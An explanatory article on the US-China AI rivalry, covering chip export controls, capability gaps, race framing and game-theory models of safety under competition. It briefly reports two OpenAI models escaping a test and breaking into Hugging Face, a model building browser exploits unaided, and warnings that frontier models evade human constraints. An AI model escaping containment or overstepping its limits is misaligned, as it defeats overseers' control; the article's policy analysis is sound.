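# The US-China AI arms race: military spending, chip export controls and the risk of mutual catastrophe

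## The rivals, the technology and the basic terms

The US-China AI arms race is the competition between the United States and China to build the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) and turn it into national power, including military power. Most of the world's leading AI companies are in these two countries. According to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), both governments see advances in AI as critical to their economic and military competitiveness. Both countries' armed forces are buying AI, and the United States also tries to slow China down by limiting which computer chips it can buy.

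People who worry about the rivalry fear two kinds of disaster, either of which could happen to a country that is ahead in AI. The first is a war that starts or escalates because of the military use of AI. Escalation is a step-by-step rise in the violence or stakes of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

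### What frontier AI is, and what it takes to build

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or "weights". During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the function, and a procedure adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the output slightly. The model learns skills such as French and tax law through this training, without anyone programming them in. The finished model can translate a letter, write software or plan a delivery route.

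Some scholars include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. A model that is no longer among the most capable can still qualify under this definition, because it can do everything it could do before. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The term has become confusing because, since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general.

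Training requires compute, the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 600 years to do that many, so developers run many thousands of chips in parallel.

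The other ingredients are data, training methods and skilled people. Data and methods are information, which can leak or be carried on a drive. Chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and customs officers can stop them at a border. Hatz credits Sastry and colleagues with the argument that this gives governments a means of controlling AI that they lack with data or algorithms. The United States uses this means through export controls, which are rules that forbid selling a product or technology to certain buyers or require a government licence for the sale. The imbalance in chips is already large. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

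Training compute does not fully determine a model's ability, though. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, yet it scored 19 points higher on Epoch's scale of general capability, a gap equal to more than a year of progress. Training methods had improved a great deal between the two models' releases. Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a larger and more expensive one, may also have helped. In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of using American products this way. The Straits Times reports that China's embassy in Washington has called such allegations "baseless".

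### Why the same model serves business, intelligence and war

Software companies publish security fixes some time before they reach every user, and anyone who studies a fix can work out the flaw behind it. Researchers at Epoch AI gave this job to GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. Opening the resulting web page in Firefox would have sent files from the user's computer to the attacker. The test ran offline, and the researchers could not repeat it against Chrome.

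A software firm would want that skill to find its own bugs, an intelligence service to read other people's files, and an army to break into an enemy's network. There is no separate military version to ban, and a data centre full of chips looks much the same whichever customer it serves.

### The actors

In the United States, the president sets AI policy, and the Commerce Department writes and enforces the chip export controls. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and Chinese models for the government. In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets policy, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, turns it into plans and regulations. President Donald Trump has dismissed calls for new federal AI rules, The Straits Times reports, while China regulates its companies' algorithms and training data and requires clear labels on AI-generated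 content.

The Pentagon runs the American armed forces. The People's Liberation Army, China's military, answers to the Communist Party. Both militaries rely heavily on technology from civilian companies. The best-known American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, mostly sell access to closed models that stay on the company's own computers. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi, often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company can shut off a closed model but cannot recall an open-weight one. For that reason, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted by The Decoder, calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

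Chip designers and chip makers are usually separate companies. Nvidia, in California, designs the most sought-after AI chips. Google designs its own with the American firm Broadcom, and Huawei is China's main designer. China's largest chip maker, SMIC, produces for Huawei without access to the best Dutch-made equipment. TSMC, on Taiwan, owns most of the factories that make the most advanced American designs. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, and a war over the island would threaten the chip supply of both rivals. Epoch's research, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, found China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain.

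### Who is ahead in late 2026

A lead is the time by which one country's or company's best AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of that scale was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, which tests AI for the American government, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. An American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, still led Epoch's index in November 2026 with a score of 174, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

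Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report, by contrast, found that the gap "has effectively closed" and that models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead, according to Business Today (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3% in October.

Part of this conflict comes from measuring the gap in different units. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, a difference of less than 6%. An American model had passed 145 in April 2025, so the gap can also be expressed as about eight months. The disagreement over whether China ever took the lead is about more than units, though on Epoch's index it did not.

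The choice of test matters at least as much. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (the parts of a website or app that users see) in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. Axios reported this result in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Another test used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs programs inside Chrome. The most capable models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability,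 so the public versions would have refused more.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranking fourth overall, according to the firm's page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, as Franzen (2026) noted in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Yet that same week, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra sharing the top spot on Epoch's scale. By early December Kimi's score was down to 46 or 47, some 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The score probably fell because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index with some harder question sets, which its trends page, *AI 趋势*, lists, and not because the model had got worse. New American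 releases in November will also have widened the gap.

China leads among open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked Chinese models in the top three places in April 2026, and Franzen expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to take first place once Moonshot posted its weights, which Moonshot did on November 4. How far these models trail the best closed ones depends on the skill. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that AISI's estimate for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

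Together, these figures suggest that the best Chinese models were between three and eight months behind the best American ones in 2026, nearer three in everyday coding and nearer eight in breaking into computers. The figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Models that companies in either country keep private could make the true lead longer or shorter.

### Arms races, the security dilemma and the nuclear comparison

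An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up its military strength in response to the other. Britain and Germany had a naval arms race before the First World War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship more powerful than any other warship. Germany began building ships to match it, and in 1909 a frightened British government ordered eight more.

An arms race can begin with a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built interceptors to shield Moscow from nuclear missiles. American planners saw this as weakening their ability to retaliate, and partly for that reason they put several warheads on each missile to overwhelm the shield. This could happen without either side wanting a war. Reassurance can calm a frightened rival but does little to stop an aggressive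 one, so the remedy depends on what is driving the race. AI that finds flaws in software is a likely source of security dilemmas, because a tool for patching one's own networks can also be used to break into someone else's.

Scholars tend to think "arms race" doesn't fit the whole competition over AI, according to Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Popular writing often uses the term that way, with the Cold War as the model. But nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, while AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity, and most of its uses have nothing to do with fighting. The same scholars accept that the wider competition could contain an arms race in military AI.

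The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect in other ways too. Private companies are building AI, whereas governments built the bomb. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and radioactive. The nearest equivalent for AI is chips, which give off no radiation and are harder to detect. A model's weights can also be published for anyone to copy, which has no parallel in nuclear history. These differences make it harder to carry out verification, the process by which one party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. AI has also had no single event like Hiroshima that persuaded every government of the danger.

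Hatz still thinks the analogy is worth keeping, because the differences between two cases can be instructive. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that locks in the leader's advantage. The Cold War also produced confidence-building measures, which are modest steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of tests, that lower the chance of misunderstanding without limiting arms. These can still be used where verification fails. However, the evidence that the analogy is useful is somewhat circular, since Hatz only included works that had already set out to learn from the nuclear case. It seems safest to use the terms of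 the nuclear age but make a separate case for each AI policy.

### A short timeline

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: The United States imposes sweeping restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
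- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that comes close to the best American systems.
- December 2025: Trump decides to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, ahead of a second meeting set for Washington in September.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, and American commentators ask whether the US lead is gone.
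- November 2026: Moonshot AI posts the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and five days later Claude Fable 5.2 sets a new record on Epoch's index.

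## Are the two countries racing toward the same thing?

A lead of a few months matters most if both countries are pursuing the same goal. Americans who talk about an AI race usually assume that goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, followed soon by superintelligence. That description fits the aims of the leading American companies well, the US government's stated aims less well, and China's least well.

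### What Washington says it wants

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". Trump said of the race that week, "America is going to win it," according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). In the plan's opening lines, which *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes, the White House describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. This goal concerns market share and standards, and a country could achieve it without building a superhuman machine.

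Later orders also emphasized leadership. The "Genesis Mission" order, which aims to speed up science with AI, places the country in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of another AI order, saying he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised version on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributes the American lead to the industry's talent and the government's refusal to burden it with regulation.

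Superintelligence, in the original sense, comes up more as a fear. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country subservient forever (in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI*, 2026). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the technology could give "an unmatched strategic advantage" to whoever controls it, and notes that a commission advising Congress on China has recommended a "Manhattan Project". Beall (2025), testifying to a House committee, also described a race to superintelligence, but as one of "humanity against time and our own creation".

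Most US spending on AI is private. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. If there is an American race to build superintelligence, the companies are running it, and the government is mostly trying to remove obstacles for them.

### What Beijing plans and pays for

China's main AI policy is called "AI Plus", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. It also covers health care, drug discovery, education and government services, according to Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution. The State Council's August 2025 guideline set targets for how widely AI is used rather than how capable it is. Smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Chan told Congress that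 Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that makes the rest of the economy more productive, and that AGI is not their goal.

Spending follows a similar pattern. A key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund is "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Beijing is also funding a drive to make its own chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) count 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and 260 hospitals using DeepSeek's models. Some of this, especially the ports, is ordinary automation that depends little on frontier AI.

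Beijing's handling of American chips is perhaps better evidence of its goals than its plans are. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, China's government made its companies seek approval to buy it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the US commerce secretary's remarks in spring 2026 suggested none had yet been sold. Beijing seems to have put independence from American suppliers ahead of speed, since a government set on reaching AGI first would probably have let its laboratories buy every chip they could get.

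### Signs that China wants the most general systems too

Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plans suggest. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba spoke in front of a giant screen reading "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", NBC News reported in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Thompson writes that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. By November, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) quotes both remarks in *Trump on superintelligence*.

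Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most observers believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. He thinks the firms see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard safety problems to the Americans and borrow the solutions.

None of this shows that the Chinese state has the same goal. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI matters but not fixed on human-level machines. State investment doesn't show which goal China has, because the same spending would serve either one. Domestic chips, for example, can run a factory or train a frontier model. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to come from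 interaction with the physical world. On that theory, a robot fund that looks like industrial policy is also a route to AGI.

It seems that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, with less compute than their American rivals, while their government has other priorities for now.

### How official language on loss of control has changed

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, gives some idea of what the Party is willing to say about the dangers of AI. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the journal's website published Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). Zhong presented loss of control as a real risk but relied largely on other people's authority, citing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance alongside the doubts of another pioneer, Yann LeCun. Zhong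 also blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety.

In September, China published version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework, which names loss of control as a risk, as the governance specialist Nicolas Miailhe noted in Zhang Yong's interview *If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (2026). But that month Beijing also dismissed a wave of American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering". The same week, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an essay that did not mention extinction, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026). Chen's first worry was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, and the second was hacking.

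On November 16, *Qiushi* printed Qing Yuan's *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Here the journal made the claim directly, without relying on foreign scientists. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on November 27 in an extract titled *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

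The proposed remedies have changed much less. Zhong and Qing use an identical sentence to recommend laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Qing attacks "unilateral export controls" and doesn't call for a slowdown. The essay proposes that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which is a slow way to deal with a threat to human survival. The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to discuss loss of control with Americans, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has changed course.

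### The case against calling it a race

Law professors Arbel and Tokson make a more basic objection than the difference between the two countries' plans. They argue that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. The Moon landing was the finish line of the space race, but a country that leads in AI has to keep its lead indefinitely. The only way to win for good would be to use a temporary advantage to conquer the rival, wreck its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. People who talk about winning rarely say that they mean this, and Arbel and Tokson think they should have to.

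They also argue that leads shrink as rivals learn from the leader, and that going faster can speed up the rival. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed others that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also learn through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies involving more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

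Countries have held leads in some other technologies for decades, including stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment, because the skill lies in factories and in the experience of the people who work there. Arbel and Tokson accept these cases but think AI is different, since its advances spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. They also accept that recursive self-improvement might make a lead last, but they doubt it will, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would remain bottlenecks.

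The last part of the argument is that talk of a race can start one by setting off a security dilemma. In the Brookings discussion, former White House official R. David Edelman asked whether American restrictions had strengthened the nationalist camp in Beijing that wanted an all-Chinese chip industry. Some companies have also promoted the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and then won lucrative contracts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper.

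These arguments count more against the idea that a country can win the race than against the idea that one can be ahead. Chinese models have stayed months behind on Epoch AI's index since 2023, even though ideas have leaked throughout that time. Washington did not invent the rivalry alone, either. Edelman thinks American politicians use the race mainly to justify policies they already wanted, but that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

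### Planning for what a rival could do

Defenders of the race framing can accept most of this and still argue that a government has to plan for what its rival could do. Beijing's intentions could change faster than anyone can build a data centre, and Washington might not find out for some time. China already has companies that want to build AGI, and Graylin, a critic of that framing, concedes that the state can steer them when it sees a critical national interest.

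A temporary lead can also be dangerous. Chan rejects describing the competition as a race, but he said it would be bad for the United States if China were first to have a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which is known for its hacking ability, and could try it on American defences. A lead of a few months would be enough for that. And if AI starts to speed up AI research sharply, a short lead could grow. Arbel and Tokson give reasons to doubt this, but a defence planner would want stronger evidence before ruling it out.

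The same reasoning applies more strongly in Beijing, because American companies say publicly that they are trying to build superintelligence.

The reply is a good reason to watch the rival closely, strengthen defences and try to stay ahead in hacking, but a poor reason to hurry toward a machine that nobody, including whoever builds it first, can control. The worst scenario, in which superintelligence lets one country disarm another, is also disputed. Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept, and Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks.

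A common argument is that America can't slow down because China won't. Graylin calls this "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He is too confident, because Beijing has treated calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But nobody has tested what China would do if both countries had to slow down together.

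### Four contests and who leads them

"Who is winning?" has different answers for the best model, military use, adoption in the economy and supply to other countries.

The United States leads on the best model, by roughly three to eight months, though Graylin puts the gap at only two to three.

There is no public measure of which country is ahead in military use of AI. The United States has the clearest record of using frontier AI in war. Graylin cites reports that planners of its operations against Iran used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was 20 months old at the time, because certifying a model for classified work can take more than a year. Graylin believes Chinese agencies face far fewer delays but gives no figures. So the United States has more experience, but it's unclear which country gets new models to its troops faster.

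China leads in adopting AI in factories. By Graylin's figures, it accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, though many of those robots use little AI. The Chinese public is also more willing to adopt AI. Klaassen and McDonald cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trust AI, against 32% in the United States. The United States is stronger in software, where businesses are used to paying for licences and AI companies earn far more from their models. China's lead in physical uses of AI isn't complete either, since Chan names the American firms Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving technology.

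The contest to supply other countries with AI is the closest of the four. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, Chan reports, and Graylin counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. When Chinese companies charge for access, they charge about a tenth of the American price. But a downloaded model may never be used, and the download earns its developer nothing. The United States is well ahead in revenue and in chips, and most Chinese models still run on chips designed by Nvidia. Both governments now make it policy to supply AI abroad. Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program in 2025, as HSToday reported in *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. China backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026, and Qing's essay urges countries to offer poorer nations computing power, training and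 lightweight AI applications.

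## Why rivals spend too little on safety: the models

The argument that America can't slow down because China won't rests partly on logic, which researchers can check with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since 2013, they have built a series of models of the AI race. In nearly all of them, rivals take more risk than they would if they could decide together. The models differ on whether the rivals can stop, mostly because of a few assumptions that mathematics can't settle.

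### One race, three possible games

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models the United States and China as each choosing whether to race to build superintelligence, in the original sense of the word, or to hold back. If neither builds it, nothing changes and the payoff is 0. If one country builds it and keeps control, that country wins and the other loses. If the builder loses control, both suffer the same disaster. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

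Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90, and the risk of disaster is 5%. A country that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, while a rival that holds back can expect 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 90 = −14. If both race, each country's chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving only the expected loss from disaster, −4.5. Changing only the risk of disaster produces three different games.

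| Risk of disaster | Both hold back | Race while rival holds back | Hold back while rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Stag hunt |
| 5% with one racer, 30% with two | 0 | 5 | −14 | −27 | Chicken |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives a payoff of 5 instead of 0. If the rival races, racing gives −4.5 instead of −14. Both countries therefore race and get −4.5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back does little because each side gains by breaking it. Cooperation needs something more, such as a penalty for cheating or a long relationship in which a country that cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow.

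The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. At a 20% risk, racing alone is worth −10, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat. A country that expects its rival to race will still race too, since racing is then worth −18 and holding back −26. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on how much the countries trust each other. In principle, an agreement needs no punishments, but each side needs a convincing way to check on the other.

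In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. An AI race becomes this game when two racers are more dangerous than one, perhaps because a lone builder can take its time over safety or because a close race could provoke a war. The LessWrong post doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the risk is the same with one racer as with two. In chicken, a country should give way to a rival that is certain to race. This gives an advantage to whichever country looks more committed to racing, so both may make commitments they can't easily reverse, and then they crash. The fear of a crash gives them a reason to bargain, but mutual restraint isn't stable by itself, because each would race if it were sure the other would not.

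In the post's model, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the risk of disaster reaches a threshold. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in the table, the threshold is 10%. It is 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad, and 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

How bad losing would be does affect how much trust an agreement needs. In the stag hunt above, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad, at −50, that threshold rises to 71%. So an American who dreads a Chinese victory has good reason to demand stronger verification, but that dread doesn't make an agreement irrational.

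Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view and call the race a "trust dilemma". They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, which together might justify racing. But they argue that under these assumptions a race also risks war between the great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so cooperation is the better strategy.

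Researchers at the think tank RAND are more cautious. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. It assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI, so neither can choose a world without it. Both countries speed up when the advantage of being first is larger than the risk they see in hurrying. When the risk looks larger, they may speed up anyway, but cooperation becomes more stable. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could also create conditions for cooperation.

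### How much safety a racer gives up

Real developers can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and most later work starts from its model. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

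Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would from the largest possible advantage in skill.

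If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. One team then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. The total gain is ε × se/μ.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The total loss is ε/2.

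The team keeps cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens when s = μ/(2e). Safety can't go above 1, so the equilibrium safety level is the smaller of 1 and μ/(2e). At that level, neither team gains by changing its choice alone.

With μ = 1 and complete enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Reducing enmity to 0.75 raises safety to 0.67 and lowers the risk to 33%. When enmity is 0.5 or lower, both teams take every precaution. Safety improves because each team minds losing less, even though neither has become more altruistic about the rest of the world.

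Information has a stranger effect. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams at μ = 1:

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. When the teams know both capabilities, the stronger one always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is a dangerous one. (In the model a leader automatically uses its lead this way, which real leaders may not.)

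Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five ignorant teams at complete enmity, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises from 50% to 80%. Each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness is less likely to hurt it, while skimping on safety improves its chances of winning as much as before. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

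The model probably understates the reasons for restraint, because no outcome in it is worse than losing to a bitter enemy. At full enmity, the US or China would consider its rival's victory as bad as the ruin of both countries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that competitors may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. The model also has only one round, so no team can see a rival cutting corners and respond.

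### What racing costs compared with a common rule

Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of the problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers three companies, not countries, during a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

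Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. Gan calculates how much danger one more month of delay removes, and how much it must remove before a company will accept the delay. Three companies under a common rule would accept it if it cut the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the required cut to 0.75 points. It also wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, which adds another 7.5 points. In total, it would require a cut of about 8.3 points, 33 times what the three would require together.

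| | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A company can finish with 0.06% of its compute because Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, making it nearly 3,000 times as large after 69 months. A common rule lowers the risk to about 4% if the companies must also put 25% of their compute into safety instead of 5%. Racing companies with the same safety budget would still face a 54% risk, partly because they respond to the extra safety by going faster. Gan criticizes the White House Accord of September 2026 on the same grounds, because it calls for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

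Restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all three. If one company slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their capability research only from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that result. The model's figures are therefore not forecasts, but estimates of how much a common rule would help if those inputs were right. If the risk from racing is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, can explain companies spending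 half their compute on capability. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of only 5 to 10%, though they don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

The benefit of delay also depends on safety research working. Gan set the productivity of this research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is another judgement taken from the scenario. If people learned nothing from safety research, going slowly would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer, and the racers would not slow down either on their own or under a common rule.

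In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. China's open-weight releases probably achieve only a little of this, because they come late and leave out much of the research behind them. The model also omits foreign rivals, who would be reading the same publications.

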